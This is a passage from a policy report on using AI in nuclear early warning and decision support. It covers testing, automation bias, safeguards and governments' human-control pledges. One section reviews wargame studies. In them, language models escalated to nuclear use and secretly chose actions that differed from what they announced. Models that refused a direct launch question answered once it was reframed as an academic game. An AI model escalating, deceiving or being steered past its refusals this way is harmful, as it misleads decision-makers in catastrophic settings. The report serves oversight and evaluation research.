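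The most important result is how often crews accept wrong advice. The break-even rule requires a similar figure for the leader, and the crews' behaviour affects how many false alarms the leader hears about. Suppose crews accept 1% of false warnings without AI. A trial would need about 280 planted false warnings with the AI and another 280 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5% by the usual statistical standard, which is a lot of work but much more practical than waiting 8,200 years.

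A crew that rejected every warning would score perfectly on a test of wrong advice, so testers also need to measure how often crews reject correct advice. Burga's experiment, which planted an AI failure, did not measure this.

Testers should also record how long crews take to detect a failure, but an average can be misleading. If a crew catches half the errors in two minutes and never notices the rest, its average detection time is two minutes because the missed errors aren't counted. The share of errors still unnoticed after, say, seven minutes would be more informative, since discovering an error after the launch order is no better than missing it.

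The hardest choice is how often to plant errors. Crews that expect one in every exercise will check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift. But if only 1 exercise in 100 contains a false warning, it takes 28,000 exercises to produce 280 of them. With 100 crews each doing one exercise a week, that would take more than five years. Planting errors during real shifts would be faster and more realistic, but there is a strong reason not to do it: in November 1979, test data reached NORAD's live displays.

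Much of the evidence no longer applies once the developers update the software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be. They think the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure. If the system were updated every six months, even a period of silent running with no false alarms would only rule out a rate above about six a year. A military could easily repeat component tests and replays after every update, but not silent running or human trials, so it would have to update the system rarely or keep each change small enough for the old results to remain relevant.

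Testers would also have to know exactly what had changed in a warning model. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, Pentagon software teams have had to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. People must also review AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. These rules concern software that AI helps to write, but a warning model would need a similar record so that testers could match their results to the right version.

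### Language models in simulated crises

Testers can compare a missile warning with what happened, but experts often disagree about whether a state in a crisis should threaten, strike or wait. Researchers studying language models as advisers have therefore put the models in simulated crises and recorded their choices.

Two studies from 2024 started much of this work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which Rivera and colleagues tested models in wargames among invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the second, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted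 when details of the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. They then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate an accident.

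| | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | twice, both through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. That is troubling for missile warning, where there is always a deadline. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of assigning them at random, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

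The games are weaker evidence about how models would behave as advisers. The models played leaders whom nobody could overrule, and every game ended with a winner, which gave them a reason to keep fighting. Two of the three all-out wars happened only because the simulation escalated a model's choice. Still, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, both already close to all-out war.

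Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, got much calmer answers with a different method. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of options. Each model answered every version of each question five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model.

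Both studies included GPT-5.2. The gap is partly because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. But even with a 2% chance of nuclear use each turn, about 27% of games of average length (about 16 turns) would include it, compared with the 64% that Payne found. Payne's figure may also count some games in which a model went straight to threatening a strategic strike. The rest of the gap probably comes from the difference between a single question and a long contest that somebody has to win. Neither study therefore gives a general rate at which language models would recommend nuclear use.

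The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked a question only once would not know whether the model would answer differently the next time. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

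The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

The language and framing of a question can change the result of a test. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent had nine models play a game in which one country could win by destroying the other with nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A tester who asked only the direct question might wrongly conclude that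 those models would never recommend a strike.

Before using a language model as an adviser, a military would therefore need to ask it the same questions many times and in many forms. The military would also have to test the complete product, including its instructions, documents and tools, because Jensen and colleagues warn that these can make a system behave differently from the underlying model. Since there is no agreed right answer, people would have to decide before testing what advice they would find unacceptable. Otherwise, they could easily explain away a bad result.

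### Who would do the testing?

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, would probably not apply to a warning system. The directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets testing requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense says senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment, unless the weapons are exempt. Software that warns a president of an attack doesn't select or fire at a target, though an error in it could do more damage than most weapons the directive covers.

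The directive may also become less strict. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* that Trump's memorandum does call for tests of security and reliability. The 90 days ended in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

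Rules also need people to apply them. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get an independent view of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30, calling some of its work redundant. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorised civilian posts before and after the cut.

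| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Other counts of the original civilian staff range from 82 to 126. The areas most relevant to missile warning have recovered better than the office as a whole, but new hires may lack the expertise of the specialists who left. Staff told GAO that they now had to oversee more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. The number of programmes the office oversees also fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some had finished testing or been cancelled. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO found a greater risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

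Hegseth argues that the Pentagon should move faster and accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations. This makes sense for something like a drone that soldiers need this year and can replace next year, but much less for nuclear warning, where a working system already exists and a single mistake could be irreversible.

Outsiders can see less of the testing than they used to. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes the test office's removal of its annual reports from public view. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them. The worry is reasonable, especially for a warning system, but withholding the reports makes independent scrutiny by Congress and the test office more important. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous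 Weapons Rules* describes a bill, approved by a Senate committee in 2026, that would put testing requirements for autonomous weapons into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would add to the test office's work in a year when the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

The Pentagon's office for responsible AI is also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April.

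Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command. This is worrying because they included people from the executive branch and Congress. But the meeting was unclassified and took place in February 2025, so the Pentagon may have secret criteria or may have written some since. Without such criteria, even fairly optimistic claims are hard to evaluate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, considers AI decision support relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, though it wants more technical research. That may be right, but to test it, someone would have to specify what result would count against it.

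The workshop's report also recommends comparing AI with other ways to achieve the same goal. If the goal is to give a president more time, for example, one alternative is to change doctrine to rely less on launch on warning. That change would carry its own risks, but it would not depend on software that takes three million failure-free days to test.

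## Which safeguards would make the human check effective?

Testing can't show that warning software is reliable enough to trust unchecked, so the people who use it have to be able to catch its mistakes. There are many proposals for helping them do this, but most of the evidence comes from medicine and online experiments rather than missile warning. Every proposal also takes time, costs money or gives up some of the benefit of having AI.

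### One channel without AI

If all the sensor data pass through one AI, a single error can mislead everyone at once. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) therefore recommends that leaders always be able to check the AI's conclusions against independent sources, and that early warning keep working if the AI fails.

The best evidence for keeping a separate warning channel without AI comes from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which officers exposed by looking at sensor data that hadn't passed through NORAD. Such a channel would preserve that kind of check. It would still need ordinary software to turn radar echoes into tracks, but no machine-learning model would filter or interpret its data. Its crew would report to the president's emergency conference without going through the officers who use the AI.

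Higgins also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. This would need fewer people than a separate channel, but it is weaker protection, because models trained on similar simulated attacks could make the same mistake. A separate channel needs a second trained crew, whose work would nearly always duplicate the first crew's. The military could limit the extra staffing by keeping AI out of the radar channel and using it only to filter the infrared data, where false tracks are a known problem.

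### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Officers could also record their own assessment before they see the AI's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with two other ways to make people reflect. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, helped by a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's answer and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. These three designs worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

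*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), also in the table, reports an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessments from the start, and others saw them only after recording their own.

| | AI's answer shown at once | Person judges first or has to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Meals: followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
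| Meals: right answer when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Meals: right answers overall | 56% | 57% |
| X-rays: agreed with a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| X-rays: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays: accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |

People who had no AI got 49% of the same meal questions right, so forced reflection recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which suggests that officers might press to have them removed.

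The X-ray differences are small, and with only 19 radiologists, some could be due to chance. The last two rows cover only the findings on which radiologists usually agree. If the differences are real, judging first gains four percentage points when the AI is wrong and loses two when it is right, so judging first would improve decisions overall only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. A good diagnostic tool is wrong much less often than that, but most alarms about a nuclear attack are likely to be false.

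The main drawback is that people become reluctant to change their minds. Radiologists who had already recorded a judgement changed it in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion on those cases. An officer who had recorded "no attack" might similarly dismiss a correct AI warning. It would be safer if any disagreement automatically triggered a call to another sensor site, so that the officer didn't have to resolve it alone.

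Judging first doesn't have to take long. The radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image on average in both groups. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 35 trauma clinicians worked under time pressure and often decided before the AI's recommendation appeared. They changed only 2 of 31 correct answers to wrong ones when the recommendation was wrong, and corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers when it was right. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people who have already decided can still benefit from good advice without following much of the bad advice.

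Making a judgement before seeing an AI's advice doesn't fully protect people from automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. In about 7% of cases, the experts dropped a correct earlier judgement after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time limits didn't make this happen more often, but they made the resulting errors larger.

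The AI has to form its judgement independently too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors a chatbot instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's opinion. In a sample of cases where the chatbot had received the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. Without those answers, the figure was 3%. A warning officer could easily mistake this kind of repetition for confirmation, so the software shouldn't receive officers' judgements until it has recorded its own.

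Officers can influence each other in the same way. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, British radiologists who gave a second opinion on a mammogram agreed with the first reader more often when that reader was more experienced. The researchers found no harm to the screening service, but junior warning officers should probably record their views before they hear the general's.

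### Showing evidence without a recommendation

A warning display could show the evidence and leave out the AI's conclusion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied how this affects the amount of evidence people need before they say yes. In their experiment, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants had no AI, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation.

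All the groups were about equally accurate, but those who saw a recommendation said yes on weaker evidence. People who saw only the evidence kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. The threshold fell most when the recommendation came with an explanation, and tools for exploring other interpretations didn't prevent the fall. Participants who knew more about the task were better at recognising themes, but a recommendation still lowered their threshold.

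A lower threshold does little harm in a word puzzle, but in missile warning it could lead an officer to accept that an attack was real on evidence the officer would otherwise have questioned. A test that measured only accuracy would not detect the change. Leaving out the recommendation slows decisions, though. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who simply received one.

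AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgement in 35% of cases without AI advice and in 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. In the first minutes of an alarm, "we don't know yet" is often the right answer, so a warning display should include it as an option.

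The trauma experiment gives some evidence in favour of recommendations. When the AI gave clinicians both information and a recommendation, their odds of deciding correctly were 1.8 times as high as without AI, while information alone brought no clear improvement. The direct comparison of the two displays was inconclusive, so Mastrianni and colleagues did not establish that adding recommendations is better. One surgeon in training pointed out that a summary of evidence can stress the wrong thing. A reasonable compromise would be to show officers the evidence, have them record a judgement, and only then show them the AI's conclusion.

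### Arguing against the alarm and practising for failure

An officer who doubts an alarm may stay silent in a room full of senior colleagues. Assigning a small team to argue that the alarm is false would make voicing doubt part of someone's job. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) describe a workshop that simulated a nuclear crisis. Participants said that objecting becomes socially risky once a group has reached a provisional consensus. They also noticed that people trusted AI when it supported their views and dismissed it when it didn't. A group that already expected an attack might therefore accept a false alarm too readily.

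In the last round of the simulation, software warned participants about where bias might enter their decisions but didn't recommend what to do. Every group played the rounds in the same order and the findings are impressions, so the workshop can't show whether the warnings helped.

There seems to be no experiment on teams that argue against a missile warning. In a loosely related study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reviewed opinions from either an AI or a colleague. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This is encouraging, though the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Adding people is not a reliable remedy in itself, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

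During a real attack, a team that always argues the warning is false would use up scarce minutes and might persuade the president to ignore a correct warning. Officers might also stop listening to it. To be useful, the team should have to name a quick check that could settle the question, such as whether a particular radar detects the missiles at the expected time.

Training with staged AI failures would prepare officers to recognise mistakes. In Burga's simulated crisis with North Korea, a single staged failure stopped most participants from following a later false warning. But people may learn to watch only for the kind of failure they have seen. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated technical process with an automated alarm and diagnosis system. Some experienced missed alarms in training, while others were only told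 that failures might occur. Experience with missed alarms reduced omission errors but had no effect on commission errors.

Military exercises should include false alarms and wrong diagnoses as well as missed attacks. The main drawbacks are the time crews must spend and the risk that they will learn to distrust the AI too much. The exercises should also run on separate equipment to keep test data off live displays.

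### Overruling the AI or switching it off

Officers may follow bad advice because they expect more blame for overruling the AI than for obeying it. Several of the trauma clinicians worried that ignoring a recommendation could cause distrust within the team or get them into legal trouble. A surgeon in training expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency.

A military could promise not to punish officers who record an honest reason for disagreeing, even if they turn out to be wrong. No experiment cited here tests such a promise, but people do respond to incentives. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying participants for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI and improved their answers.

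This promise could also protect carelessness or allow one officer to suppress a genuine warning. It should therefore cover officers who report doubts, without letting them stop the warning from going up the chain of command. The president would then receive both the AI's warning and the officer's reason for doubting it.

Officers will sometimes need to switch the AI off, for instance when it loses a sensor feed or receives data unlike anything in its tests. There should be written rules for this before a crisis, and the duty commander should be able to switch it off without asking Washington. But the rules can't rely on someone noticing that the AI has failed. Lin (2025) warns in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that users often can't tell when AI isn't working, and recommends an independent monitor that can intervene.

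Switching off the AI could leave officers with more data than they can handle, so they would need regular shifts without it to stay in practice. An enemy might also try to trigger a shutdown just before an attack. And if officers have already seen the AI's estimate of "94% likely", they will still remember it after the software is switched off. They would have to redo the assessment from the direct sensor data, preferably with someone who hasn't seen the estimate.

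### Where AI is least risky

Some uses of AI need these safeguards much more than others. Lin lists six conditions that make an application less risky and roughly rates how well each function of nuclear command meets them. The table applies those ratings to four uses, with maintenance classed as force management, warning assessment as situation monitoring, and generating options during a crisis as decision-making.

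| Condition | Maintenance | War planning | Warning assessment | Option generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes are fairly low | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reservations |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| People can check the output against facts | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| People can isolate the AI from the rest of the system | Yes | Sometimes | Depends | No |
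| People can limit the worst results of a failure | Yes | Yes | Depends | No |

Maintenance meets all six conditions. Software might predict that a pump in a missile silo will fail within a month. A mechanic can inspect the pump, engineers can count how often such predictions are right, and the base can return to its old inspection schedule if the software performs badly.

War planning may be less safe than it looks in the table. Planners have months to review an AI's suggestions, but they may not use that time to check them, and an error they miss could end up in the president's book of options, where it would no longer be isolated or low-stakes. Agahi uses the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, to illustrate the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them.

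The ratings for warning assessment also seem too high. Analysts have time to review an AI's report on activity at a missile base over several weeks, but not its report on a missile that may land in ten minutes. They can check a filter for infrared tracks against real cases, but not an estimated chance of attack, so the filter meets the conditions far better.

Using software to generate options during a crisis meets almost none of Lin's conditions. The same software would be less risky in peacetime, when planners could spend weeks looking for options it had left out. Lin intends the conditions as a starting point for discussion, not a pass-fail test, but they are a good reason to do as much of this work as possible before a crisis.

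### A moratorium or a limited role?

A stricter approach would be a moratorium on opaque models in warning and decision support until someone shows that they are safe. Lin wants states to avoid only a narrow set of uses "at all costs". He considers many others harmless or helpful and says too little is known to classify the rest. A moratorium would rule out those uncertain uses for now.

The argument for doing so is that the benefits are small compared with the possible harm. Lin expects AI to improve attack warning only a little, because physics limits how early sensors can detect a missile. He also doubts that it would make anyone more certain about an adversary's intentions. If he is right, a state would lose little by waiting.

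*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agrees that humans must decide on nuclear use but proposes using AI to forecast how an adversary would react to each American option. In its example, the United States considers destroying a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it.

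That is right if AI predicts better, but it is hard to see how anyone would find out. Researchers could test some forecasts against past conventional conflicts, but they have no comparable record for nuclear strikes on Guam or Hawaii, so they couldn't tell whether 2% should have been 0.2% or 20%. Human planners have no such record either, and Peters could reasonably reply that a model at least makes their guesses explicit. But calling the forecast "one input" may not stop it from dominating the decision, as the AI's estimate seems to have done for some of Burga's players.

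A full moratorium would also ban useful software, such as filters for false tracks or programs that recognise broken sensors. A narrower rule would fit the evidence better, allowing opaque models where engineers can compare their output with many real cases. Planners could also use forecasts like Peters's in peacetime, when they have weeks to argue about them. But the rule would bar opaque models from estimating the chance that an attack is under way, or ranking the president's options, while missiles may be in the air. If AI turned out to be better than people at those tasks, the rule would lose some accuracy, but a state could relax it if good evidence of this appeared.

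### Ending launch on warning

Nearly all of these safeguards need time, which is scarce mainly because of launch on warning. If the president planned to launch only after a warhead had landed, officers could wait for the radar, hear the case against the alarm and reassess the data without AI. Lin adds that longer timelines might also reduce the pressure to use AI.

The United States could end launch on warning in two ways. It could keep its missiles ready but decide not to launch them on a warning alone. Or it could take them off alert, for example by making physical changes that would delay a launch. A decision not to launch on warning would be simpler, but a president could reverse it in a moment.

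The military objection is that alert missiles deter an attack. In 2025, before he took over Strategic Command, Richard Correll rejected a lower alert level in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He argued that the land-based missiles are the most responsive and widely dispersed part of the American arsenal, which complicates any plan to attack them. To destroy them, an enemy would have to launch a full-scale attack on the United States, which the prospect of retaliation deters.

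Much of this argument doesn't depend on a fast launch. An attacker would have to hit every silo whether the missiles inside could leave in five minutes or five hours. A high alert level adds the possibility that the silos would be empty by the time the warheads arrived. That may strengthen deterrence somewhat, but the submarines would survive to retaliate anyway. Correll also describes the communications system linking the president to the forces as "ironclad". If it is, the president should be able to order a launch after an attack as well as before one. Correll was defending alert levels, so the United States could accept his whole argument and still decide not to launch on warning.

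The objection has more force if an attack might kill the president or cut those links. The United States would then need a reliable way for a successor to take over. Taking missiles off alert also creates a danger, because two states might rush to make their missiles ready again in a crisis and each might mistake the other's preparations for an attack. Deciding not to launch on warning therefore looks like the better first step for the United States. It would be riskier for a country without submarines or other forces that could survive an attack.

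More time wouldn't solve every problem with AI. A leader who believed a mistaken forecast could still strike first, before any missiles were in the air.

### A warning at minute four

An invented case shows how the safeguards could work together. During a tense week, sunlight reflects off high clouds above a Russian missile field, and American infrared satellites register 40 hot spots. An AI combines the satellite data with intelligence reports about a Russian exercise. Four minutes after the supposed launch, it reports a 94% chance of an attack. Real missiles from this field would appear on radar by about minute 15 and land at minute 30. Launching the American missiles takes about five minutes, so the president would have to give the order by minute 25 to save those in silos.

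| Minute | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Officers see "94% likely attack" | Officers study the infrared data and record "don't know yet". They then see the AI's conclusion, which says only that the hot spots look like missiles |
| 5 | They pass on the warning | They pass on the warning and their doubts |
| 8 | A general tells the president that an attack is under way, "with high confidence" | A general gives the president both assessments and explains which one came from AI |
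| 10 | The president hears the options for retaliation | The team arguing against the alarm notes that the hot spots lie where sunlight is hitting the cloud tops, and that radar should detect any missiles by minute 15 |
| 15 | Radar detects nothing. The AI assumes that the radar is jammed and lowers its estimate to 91% | The radar crew tells the conference directly that its equipment is working and detects nothing |
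| 17 | The president is still considering a launch | The conference ends |

Without the safeguards, the president might still ask about the radar or refuse to launch. But nothing in the briefing would suggest that the evidence conflicted, and the president would have only eight more minutes to discover the conflict. With the safeguards, the radar crew's report is the most important part of the check. The earlier steps matter because the president learns from them that the warning is uncertain and that better evidence will arrive at minute 15.

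If the attack were real, the radar would confirm it at minute 15, leaving the president ten minutes to choose a response. The safeguards would therefore have little downside in this case, even under launch on warning.

These safeguards would be much harder to use if the AI reported missiles from a submarine near the coast. Such missiles could land after 10 to 15 minutes, so the president would have to order a launch between minutes 5 and 10. A warning at minute four would leave between one and six minutes, which is hardly enough for officers to record their judgements and brief the president, let alone for the president to hear an argument that the alarm was false. If the United States had given up launch on warning, the president could wait until minute 15, when either warheads would have landed or the alarm would have turned out to be false.

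## What have governments promised, and can other states check it?

A country could adopt all of these safeguards and still be destroyed because of a false alarm in another country's warning system. Nuclear-armed states therefore have good reason to care how their rivals use AI, and seven of the nine have publicly promised some form of human control. Some of these similar-sounding promises cover the assessment of warnings, but others cover only the final decision to launch.

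### "Informing" and "executing"

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France made the broadest of these promises in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. Two months later the Biden administration made almost the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, saying it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, quotes both texts and most of the other national statements discussed here.

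The promise covers actions that are critical to "informing" a decision, so it extends to the assessment of warnings by satellites, radars and watch officers, which all inform a president who has to decide whether to launch. But the three governments did not define "critical". Suppose software deletes infrared tracks that it classifies as sunlight. Deleting one such track hardly seems critical, so perhaps no human needs to see it. If the track was really a missile, though, deleting it may have been critical to the president's decision. Someone would have to look at every deleted track to catch such an error, and then the filter would save no work. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, considers it unclear whether "the loop" includes early-warning assessment at all.

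The definition of "in the loop" that the Pentagon adopted in 2012 requires an operator to select specific targets and authorise the weapon to engage them. That is clear enough for a drone, but it doesn't cover an officer who judges whether a radar echo is a missile, because that officer isn't selecting a target.

The American wording has since become looser. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the next NPT review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. This dropped the words "all actions critical to" from the 2022 version, which requires a human in every critical action. One human somewhere in the process might satisfy the new version. Strategic Command's 2026 wording is "advising and executing", which could be narrower still, because a filter that removes a track affects what the president knows without advising anyone.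 These changes may just be loose drafting, and the Arms Control Association treats the May report as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy. Still, the newer texts would give more room to an official who wanted to automate more of the warning chain.

American law covers less than American policy. In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The principle requires human action to carry out a launch order, as when missile crews verify the codes, but it doesn't cover how the president reaches the decision. The section is also a statement of policy, and "should not" is weaker than a ban. In April 2023, four members of Congress introduced a bill to write the Pentagon's broader human-in-the-loop policy into law. The Arms Control Association's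 list of American commitments includes no statute later than section 1638.

In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain separately promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". On its own, this promise covers the prime minister's decision but allows extensive use of AI at lower levels. Britain's commitment on "informing" comes from the joint paper, which France also cited in its report to the 2026 conference.

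### China, Russia and the others

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, urged China and Russia to match these declarations, according to OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (2024). China partly did so that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This promise is much narrower than the one Washington had made with its allies, because it covers only the decision itself and would let AI do everything that leads up to it.

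China added in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems must be under human control. Responsibility is a weak standard here because a leader completely misled by an AI would still be responsible for the launch.

Russia reported to the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. The phrase comes from an unofficial machine translation, so the exact wording may be unreliable, but it could cover either the whole warning chain or only the leaders' decision. In December 2024, Russia told the UN that international agreements should avoid terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" because international law doesn't clearly define them. Russia is right that other states can't show a promise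 has been broken if its terms have no agreed meaning, but the same problem applies to "decisive role".

India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". In October its UN delegate, Manish Tewari, said that humans "should" take the decision and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan has gone further by supporting "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 it also joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the outcome document of a summit in South Korea on military AI, which repeats the "informing and executing" wording. The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea.

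| Promise | Covers the assessment of warnings? | Covers the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Yes, if the action is "critical" | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes, if the action is "critical" | Yes |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Yes, but perhaps only one human somewhere | Yes |
| Strategic Command, 2026 | Perhaps only the advice to the president | Yes |
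| Section 1638 | No | Assumes that the president decides |
| Britain's AI strategy, June 2022 | No | Yes |
| US and China, November 2024 | No | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Yes |
| India, 2026 | No | Yes |
| Pakistan, 2024 summit document | Yes, if the action is "critical" | Yes |

Even the broadest of these promises allows nominal control. An officer who approves every alert within two seconds still counts as a human "involved" in informing the president, and Lin's hypothetical chain, which has no people until the end, would satisfy the narrower promises. None of the governments has promised its officers independent information, enough time or the freedom to disagree. SIPRI (2025) calls on states to go beyond "human in the loop" and discuss exactly how much control they require, with clear red lines.

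### The UN resolution

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025. It demands that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice and confirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell other countries how they are doing so, voluntarily and without harming their national security. The resolution isn't legally binding, and Mexico, which proposed it, assured delegates that it would create no new mechanism and cost nothing, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

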